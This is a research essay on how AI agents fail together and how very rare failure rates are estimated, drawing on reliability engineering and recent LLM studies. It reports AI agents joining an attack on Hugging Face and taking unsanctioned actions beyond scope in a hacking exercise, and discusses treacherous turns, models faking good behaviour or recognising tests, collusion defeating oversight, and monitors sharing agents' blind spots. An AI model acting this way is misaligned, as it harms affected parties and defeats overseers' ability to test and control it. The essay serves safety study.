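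Larger groups need more detailed models. The NRC's plant models use the *alpha-factor model*, which separately estimates how often a failure involves one component, two components, three components and so on. The handbook reserves the beta-factor model for cases where information is scarce or a simple method will do. The alpha-factor model needs three numbers for a group of three pumps, but it would need 30,000 for a group of 30,000 agents. The NRC generally avoids large groups, partly because there is too little operating experience with them.

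Even for small groups, data on common-cause failures are becoming scarcer. Ma and colleagues count about 33 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020. Events in which the whole group failed completely fell from five a year to one every two years. This decline is good for the plants, but it makes the remaining risk harder to estimate. AI developers can't build up such a record at all, because their systems change too fast.

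Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in digital control systems that people tend to confuse. Redundant copies of the same software may fail together, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense, or one digital system may fail and disable many components that depend on it. They recommend modelling the second kind of dependency explicitly, because analysts can trace it in the plant's design. Many shared causes among AI agents can be traced in the same way, such as a login service or a database that all of them use, and a list of these services would be more useful than an estimated β.

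Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes a more flexible way to model dependence, using *copulas* from finance and insurance. Copulas are mathematical functions that join the probability distributions of separate components into one. They let an analyst model each component by itself, then choose how strongly the components fail together and whether they do so mainly in extreme cases. Perrier acknowledges that there is little data on AI failures to fit such models to, and proposes starting with a "lookalike" distribution, taken from comparable machinery and adjusted for a small chance of extreme failure, then updating it as real data arrive. This seems reasonable for something like a warehouse robot, where older robots are a fair comparison, but weaker for estimating dependence, because older machines did not all run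 copies of one set of weights.

### What a record without failures shows

An unknown shared rate has one advantage over a known one, since experience can reduce it. In Krueger's two worlds, a single day is enough, because a system that has not destroyed the world by evening is the safe kind.

With a gamma distribution the learning is gradual. After T years of operation without a failure, added up over all the systems, the estimated rate falls from m to

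m / (1 + Tm/k)

Suppose the population has run long enough that one failure was expected, and none has happened. If the failure rate was known for certain, the estimate doesn't change, and the lack of failures was luck. At k = 1 the estimate falls by half, and at k = 0.1 it falls to an eleventh. For a population of constant size, the chance of a failure in the following year then drops from 50% to 33% at k = 1, and from 21% to 6% at k = 0.1. A year without failures therefore lowers the estimate more when people were more uncertain at the start.

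Someone who starts with an uncertain estimate of a 5% chance of failure a month, and then sees no failures in three years, should lower that estimate. This is the strongest argument against multiplying a first guess by a large number of systems or years.

However, the calculation counts every hour of every system as evidence, which is wrong for shared causes that come from outside the systems. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran for a year without failures, that would be strong evidence that they seldom fail separately. For the risk of a faulty update that reaches all of them, each update counts as one trial, and there may be ten in that year. Running ten times as many agents would provide ten times as much evidence about separate failures but no more about faulty updates.

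A more serious difficulty arises if systems behave differently once the stakes or their opportunities change. Suppose that before deployment someone considers three possibilities:

- a 90% chance that the system is sound;
- a 5% chance that it has an ordinary fault, which shows itself about once in a thousand hours;
- a 5% chance that it behaves well until it has the opportunity to gain something important by misbehaving.

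After 10,000 hours without a failure or such an opportunity, the probability of the ordinary fault has fallen to about two in a million. The third possibility has risen from 5% to 5.3%, because a clean record was just as likely under it as under the first. Another million hours of the same kind would leave it at 5.3%. Krueger made this reservation about his own example. He thought the absence of visible danger was some evidence that an advanced system is safe, but not strong evidence, because of the possibility of a *treacherous turn*, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it can succeed by other means.

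This can happen even if a system has no hidden aims. An agent that has only read files has had no chance to delete a customer's database, so its record is weak evidence of how it will behave once it has permission to do so. Companies also tend to grant permissions to many agents at once. The relevant failure rate may then change for all of them on the same day, after a long period in which every estimate was falling.

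Evidence about the new situation has to come from that situation or a convincing imitation of it. Developers can stage an opportunity, for instance by leaving a password where an agent will find it, and see what the agent does. A system of the third kind will pass this test too if it can tell that the opportunity is staged.

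## Evidence that AI systems fail together

Nobody has measured how often AI agents in ordinary use fail from a shared cause. Researchers have instead given many programs or models the same tasks and counted how often they fail on the same ones. Software engineers started this work in the 1980s with human-written programs.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run, and the system uses the majority output for each input. If the versions fail independently, a majority will very rarely be wrong on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile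 interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and checked the answers against those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, when their individual failure rates imply about 127 if failures are independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when we would expect less than one under independence, and eight failed together on two inputs.

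In the preliminary analysis, every common fault occurred at both universities, so a shared teacher was probably not the cause. The specification was not an obvious cause either, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. This fault made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Another fault was forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. It made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The same misunderstanding can therefore cause many joint failures or very few, depending on the rest of the program.

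Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program, and had originally claimed only that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if each failed independently.

### Why separate work produces the same failures

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985 that needs no contact between the programmers. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. Two versions written independently then both fail with probability

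P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The result equals the independent figure, p², only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. Two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, but would do so on only one in a million if their failures were independent. Three versions fail together on one in 100,000, instead of one in a billion.

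In describing this theory, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) note in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that hard inputs can come from an ambiguous specification or from training that the programmers share. They repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students, asking 23 models in five agent systems, such as Claude Code and Codex, to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, at least two of these 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently.

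More than half of the programs never failed. The most common mistake among the rest was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. However, a single very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting mostly removed the unusual faults and helped much less with the mistake that programs had in common. The worst 5% of single programs failed about 429 times or more per million inputs, and the worst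 5% of groups failed about 419 times or more.

### Copies, related models and unrelated models

Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, because there is randomness in their outputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection this gives in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, with five attempts for each combination of language and prompt style. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, grouped the rest and took each group's majority answer. They then compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if failures were independent. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference to how much its failures overlapped with others.

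*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge other models' answers, including two that started from the same base model and differed only in the random seed of their later training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

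The table compares closely related systems with less closely related ones. Each row uses a different measure, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Measure | Closely related | Less closely related | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain that voting among five programs achieved (Nogueira and colleagues) | One model: 24% | Two or more models: 44% | 100% |
| Correlation between judges' errors (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | Same base model, different seeds: 0.36 to 0.39 | Different models: 0.24 | 0 |
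| Pairs of faulty programs that failed on exactly the same inputs (Ron and colleagues) | Same agent system: 65% | Different agent systems: 55% | close to 0% |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong (Kim and colleagues) | Same company and base architecture: about 54% | Different company and architecture: about 40% | 13% |

Related systems fail together more often than unrelated ones in every row, but unrelated systems are still far from independent. In the last row, models that share neither a company nor an architecture are 27 percentage points above chance, and sharing both adds about 14 points. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Coming from the same company added only two points.

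Copies of a good model can be more reliable than a mixed group that includes weaker models, even though the copies gain less from voting. In the programming study, groups of five programs from one model were fully correct 94% of the time, against 91% for mixed groups. This is probably because the strongest models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups.

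Models from different companies can also be closely related without customers knowing it. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related. A customer who bought both for safety would have had almost no protection against these shared errors.

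These studies are good evidence that models share blind spots, but their percentages can't serve as a β for agents in ordinary use, because a wrong exam answer is very different from a serious failure. The studies also can't fully separate the effects of shared training from those of shared difficulty. Separately trained models might choose the same wrong answer because it is the most tempting one, much as the students made similar mistakes in geometry.

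### Whether better models fail more alike

If models make more similar mistakes as they improve, protection by diversity will weaken over time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for such a trend among 130 models. They measured similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. κ is 0 for models that agree no more than this, and positive for models that make more similar mistakes. The researchers sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to account for the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that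 more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture.

In programming, Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite of the trend on exam questions. The failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, while weaker models tended to fail on the same tests. The task format may explain the difference, because a multiple-choice question can contain one wrong option that attracts every capable model, whereas a programming task has no list of options. Agents' work is more like programming, so the trend on exam questions may not apply to them.

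Even if better models make more similar mistakes, they need not fail together more often. Two models that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, are both wrong on 9% of questions. Two models that are each right 95% of the time, and always wrong on the same questions, are both wrong on only 5%. The second pair is safer overall, although its second model adds no protection against the first model's mistakes.

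Shared failures become a serious problem when one model has to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The study doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, but a monitor with the same blind spot as an agent would plausibly miss the agent's worst mistakes.

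### Safety techniques that fail in the same conditions

Developers hope to make AI safer by combining several imperfect protections, an approach called *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much this approach depends on the protections failing independently. Suppose there are ten protections, each fails 10% of the time, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, all ten fail one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, so nine of the protections add nothing.

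If a shared cause were behind 1% of each layer's failures, about the share found for pumps, the whole defence would fail about one time in a thousand. That is ten million times as often as it would if the layers failed independently.

Dung and Mai examine seven techniques for training or designing safe AI systems and ask which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three of the techniques have almost all their failure conditions in common:

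- *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, which uses another model's ratings, based on written principles;
- *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which trains a capable model under the supervision of a weaker one.

All three techniques could fail if a model learned early on to fake good behaviour, if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. The techniques also fit easily into the way companies already train models, so the easiest layers to combine are the ones most likely to fail together. Two AI systems could collude to defeat the second and third techniques, whereas the first relies on people's ratings.

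The researchers see more promise in pairing *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, with *representation engineering*, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. They argue that debate could expose a model that fakes good behaviour, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering doesn't depend on a human judge or on preventing collusion, as debate does. In their detailed discussion, though, both could still fail if training generalises badly. Of the seven techniques, they think only *Scientist AI*, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals, avoids that danger. They expect such systems to be less capable at first, which would give companies a strong incentive to build something else.

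This is a theoretical analysis, which the researchers call exploratory and uncertain. They judged whether a technique could fail in each condition, but didn't measure how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail. Their findings can help in choosing which techniques to combine, but don't give the probability that a combination would fail. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which may be useful extra layers because they differ in kind from the techniques they analysed.

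### Two failures outside the laboratory

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Windows software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. This was a clear common-cause failure, because the machines crashed from the same update and did not have to pass the fault to one another. Computers without CrowdStrike's software kept working. The software was not a language model, but AI companies can also send one change to a very large number of users within hours.

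In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. Either the circumstances made joining likely for many agents at once, or the agents influenced each other. The agents had communicated, so shared model weights are not the only possible explanation. About 500 agents did not join, so what the agents had in common did not fully determine what each one did.

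### What diversity can achieve

The evidence from AI systems supports using different models where a harm requires several failures together. Voting improved the results of a mixture of models nearly twice as much as those of copies of one model, but the gain was still less than half what it would have been if the models had failed independently. Using different suppliers also limits the damage from one bad update. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, did not crash computers that didn't run its software. But different suppliers don't protect against a fault in a login service or cloud provider that all the agents share.

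A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 15 models that answered questions about the Colombian legal system. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

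The choice of models matters more than how many companies they come from. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a model from Google's Gemma family resembled those of a large Qwen model more than the errors of two Qwen models of different sizes resembled each other. Adding a second model helped most when one of the pair tended to withhold a verdict and the other tended to give one. The experiment tested only six arrangements, so these results are only suggestive, but they agree with wider evidence that a model's brand is a poor guide to whether it fails independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives several reasons: suppliers train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. Any number of models may also work from the same faulty specification, with no way to challenge it.

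Buyers would do better to compare the models' errors on their own tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, removing one cluster of judges with similar errors turned the majority from wrong to right in 150 of 319 cases. The researchers chose those cases because the majority was wrong, so nobody could expect the same improvement in ordinary use, where the correct answers are unknown. The result still shows how much influence a group of similar judges can have when each gets a full vote.

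In theory, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, the two will fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller developed this idea from Eckhardt and Lee's work. Ron and colleagues conclude that changing the model, agent system and programming language did not make the methods different enough to achieve this. A stronger candidate is a language model combined with a different kind of protection, such as a fixed rule that prevents an agent from deleting a database. The rule may have faults of its own, but it won't misread a misleading message as a second language model might.

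Using more diverse models can also reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants. Employers hired the best-suited people when they used the latest model from each AI company, although those models had more similar errors than a random selection. But similar errors can leave more applicants without any interview. In a simpler version, each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Independent rankings would leave about 0.3% of applicants without an interview. The share was about 20% when each employer used a different model, and would be 75% if they all used the same one. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so these rejections were not necessarily all errors.

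If one failure is enough to cause the harm, using several models gives no such protection. Suppose a company divides 30,000 agents equally among three unrelated models. One bad update disables 10,000 agents instead of 30,000, but three sets of updates can go wrong. If every update is equally risky, the average number of agents lost stays the same. The company gains only if losing all its agents at once is more than three times as bad as losing a third of them.

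## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

A company that runs 30,000 agents and accepts a 1% chance of a serious failure each year needs agents that fail no more than about 4 times in 100 billion hours. Buying from three suppliers instead of one doesn't relax that limit. The company also needs evidence that its agents meet the limit, and the obvious way to get it is to run them many times and count the failures.

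### How far plain testing can go

Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without failing. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≤ 3/n (approximately)

A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a hundred million takes about 300 million trials without a failure, or about 474 million if one failure occurs. A system that fails exactly one time in a hundred million has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 million trials without a failure. It would need to be about 28 times more reliable to have a 90% chance.

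To show that a population of agents has less than a 1% risk of a serious failure each year, the whole population must run for about 300 years without one, however many agents it contains. More agents accumulate operating hours faster, but each agent must then meet a stricter limit on its failure rate.

Short queries are easier to test than agents. Language models answer billions of them a day, so a large company could run 300 million as a test. But a person or program has to check the answers. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, people will have 300 false alarms to examine. If the checker can't detect some kind of harm, running more trials won't reveal that harm. For agents, time alone is a problem, since 300 million eight-hour runs would occupy 30,000 agents for about nine years.

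Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic case against relying on such tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If aircraft software may fail only once in a billion hours, the 3/n bound requires three billion hours of testing, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around this. One was to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but the extrapolation would have to go far beyond any data. The other was N-version programming, but engineers would then have to observe how often the versions fail together, and those joint failures are as rare as the event they set out to measure.

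### What other evidence can add

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking how a record without failures should change someone's beliefs. For a person who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has about a 50% chance of running for another t. More generally, the chance that it fails within the next s hours is

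s / (t + s)

This evidence alone doesn't justify expecting a system to last much longer than it already has. Any stronger claim needs evidence from before the test, such as the quality of the design, the record of similar products or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence counts, but doubted that it could support a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

Suppose a developer wants to show a failure rate of one in a hundred million but can run only a million trials, and the system passes them all. This practically rules out a rate of one in 100,000, at which we would expect about ten failures. But it hardly helps to decide between the target and a rate ten times worse, because a system with the worse rate would still have a 90% chance of passing every trial. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely before the test should now give the target a 52%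 chance. To be 95% confident in the target after the test, they would have had to be 94.6% confident before it.

Testing can rule out frequent failures, but confidence about rare ones comes almost entirely from what people believed before testing. That belief has the best support when the design makes a failure impossible. For example, an agent without the password to a database can't delete its contents, however badly it reasons. The developer then has to check that the agent can't obtain the password, which is a much narrower question than how the agent will behave in every situation.

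### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A pass-or-fail test discards useful information. A query that got a harmless answer may still have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful one, and a second query may have had a chance of one in a billion. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which researchers mostly from Anthropic published in February 2025, uses these differences to predict failures that have not yet happened:

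1. Draw some hundreds of test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through them.
5. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would reach, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert this score back to a probability.

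The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution takes one of three forms. The researchers assume the *Gumbel* form, which gives a straight line on this plot.

The example below illustrates the forecast. The figures in the first two rows are invented, and the rest follow from the straight line, along which the logarithm of the probability shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries.

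| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 test queries once, they would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. But according to the forecast, a deployment with a million queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about one in every fifteen times someone sends it.

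The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

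The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, and overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across up to 500,000 queries, with one answer per query. This chance could be high even when no single query was very likely to produce one. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

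These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword to save computation, although a model can word dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The method's average error was only a factor of about 1.5, and it correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another test, the method forecast how likely a model would be to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of tens of thousands of system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. It did well, though a model may act differently when it has no list of options to choose from. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the method did no better than the bell curve.

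Because the line depends on only ten queries, a different test set can give quite a different forecast. The test set may also be too small to contain any of the most dangerous queries. In one experiment, the method tended to overestimate, and more so the further it extrapolated. The researchers studied deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, but think the method could extend to billions of queries. Nobody has checked an extrapolation from 1,000 queries to a billion, which is a factor of a million, so such a forecast is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a measured risk.

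### Making rare outputs common

Estimating each query's elicitation probability is the step that requires the most computation, because an output that appears one time in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of samples to measure well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) shows how to reduce this computation with *importance sampling*, in which researchers sample from an altered system where the rare event is common, then correct for the alteration.

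Researchers first create an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. They collect answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of them. Of 500 answers, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as one ten-thousandth of an answer. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in 100,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

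Angell and colleagues tried this on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The new method gave similar probabilities to plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

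Rewording a request often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. When asked one question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer. With another wording of the same question, the chance was 28%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when another user asks the same question in different words.

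To see whether the estimates could predict the risk of new queries, the researchers took 7,725 reworded requests and split them at random, with 30% for testing and 70% standing in for deployment. If F is the share of test queries whose risk is below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − F^n

The predictions matched the larger set well, but that set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and the two sets probably contained different wordings of the same requests. The result is good evidence that the method can predict the risk from new wordings, but weaker evidence about new subjects or much larger deployments.

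Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 plain samples per request, and they left out requests whose samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their estimates, down to about five in a trillion, are far lower than anything they could check this way. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. They used an AI judge to identify harmful answers, and it can make mistakes.

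In September 2026, Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated the rates of much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrain the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model close to the original. Their method needs only a signal that points towards the failure, whereas Angell's needs examples of harmful answers to construct the unsafe version, and these may be impossible to find for a very rare failure. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could be how likely the agent is to issue a delete command, even though most such commands would fail for lack of permission.

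The tests used two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and covered events as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 samples on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events that rare fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. This family concerned whether certain tokens appeared in the text. Nobody has yet shown similar accuracy for a long agent run on a leading model.

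Importance sampling can also greatly underestimate a failure rate without any sign of trouble. Suppose an agent could delete a database in two ways, and the altered model makes only the less likely one common. The samples will contain plenty of deletions and the estimate will look steady, but it will usually leave out most of the risk. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the samples can't show whether the altered model has missed a way the failure can happen.

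### Estimating from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without having to produce one, even in an altered model. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts by adding a detector to the model to judge whether an output would be catastrophic. The researchers then describe the whole range of inputs mathematically, such as by their average and how they vary, rather than running particular inputs through the model and detector. They work out how each layer of the network changes this description, and use the final result to calculate the probability that the detector is triggered.

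Knowing a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a small failure rate. Suppose a model fails only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds about one time in a million. The model then fails about once in 10^18 trials, so sampling would take about that many trials to find a failure. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calculates that someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million samples in total.

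The saving depends on the conditions being independent. ARC describes how its layer-by-layer method can wrongly assume independence. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next layer computes the same answer and compares the two. The answers always agree, but the method may treat them as separate coin tosses and put the chance of agreement at 50%.

At that stage, methods from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had beaten plain sampling, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, but not importance sampling. The team then turned to theory on simpler networks. Its latest result, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), is for multilayer perceptrons (a simple kind of neural network) with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes matched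 the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With the computation needed for N samples, the method also sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

However, the method relies on the network's weights being random, and a network with random weights has not learned anything. Training adds structure that the method would have to account for, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet know how to do this in general. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the problem. ARC has also spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. The approach is worth pursuing because it might reveal a danger that a model never shows in tests, but it can't yet estimate the failure rate of any AI system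 in use.

### Rates from test runs

Some failures are common enough to count directly. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions by agents during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* gives these figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
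| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of all runs and in 21% of Mythos 5's runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. This suggests they take such actions less often than Mythos 5, but that is too few runs to show that their rate is very low.

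These percentages do not estimate how often agents do such things in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, a configuration the public can't buy. The task was also unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because it was difficult and, in some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. The ten runs were not independent, since most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity and some agents reused accounts that another had left behind. AISI also couldn't tell how far the agents believed the situation was fictional.

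Multiplying 8% by the number of agents in use would therefore be meaningless. The figures still show that the behaviour is not extremely rare under these conditions. Converting them into a deployment rate would require knowing how often similar conditions arise in practice and how much the usual filters reduce the risk.

### When test results stop applying

All these estimates assume that deployment resembles the test. Suppose one real query in 10,000 concerns a subject missing from the test set, and the model fails on 1% of those queries. They alone produce a failure rate of one in a million, but the developer could run the test for ever without seeing one of these failures. Attackers widen the gap between test and deployment because they look for inputs the developer did not try. Sampling test queries from real traffic helps with ordinary use, but past traffic can't represent uses that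 people have not thought of yet.

A second assumption is that systems behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, never fails in those, and behaves normally in the rest. Its measured failure rate is then a tenth of its real one. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, 300 million trials without a failure count as only 300,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a hundred million to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its real failure rate. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since a model that takes a situation for a game may do things that it wouldn't do to real people.

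Better estimation doesn't solve this problem by itself. Importance sampling can precisely measure how a model responds to a prompt that looks like a test, but a real prompt may look different, and Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording matter a great deal. Still, ARC points out that a model pretending to be safe will probably misjudge occasionally whether it is being tested. Its chance of misbehaving in tests would then be tiny but higher than a safe model's, and a good enough estimator could detect the difference. This would fail if the model misbehaved only when it had an opportunity that the testers could not imitate.

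Updates also limit how much evidence can accumulate. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, and that developers should then retest the affected parts. If a company replaces its model every two months, 30,000 agents can accumulate at most 44 million hours on each version. Even with no failures, the 3/n bound would be about 7 in 100 million per hour, which is more than a thousand times the limit of 4 in 100 billion. If the changes are small, the record of earlier versions still provides some evidence, but how much is a matter of judgement. Agents that keep altering their own memory or configuration have no fixed version to test.

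### Raising exposure in stages

Since no test can show in advance that a very large deployment is safe, developers can start with a small one and expand it as evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an idea of how fast they can expand. The table assumes no failures so far, trials that are all of the same kind, and no other evidence about the failure rate.

| Size of the next stage, compared with all trials so far | Chance of at least one failure in it |
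|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| The same size | 50% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |

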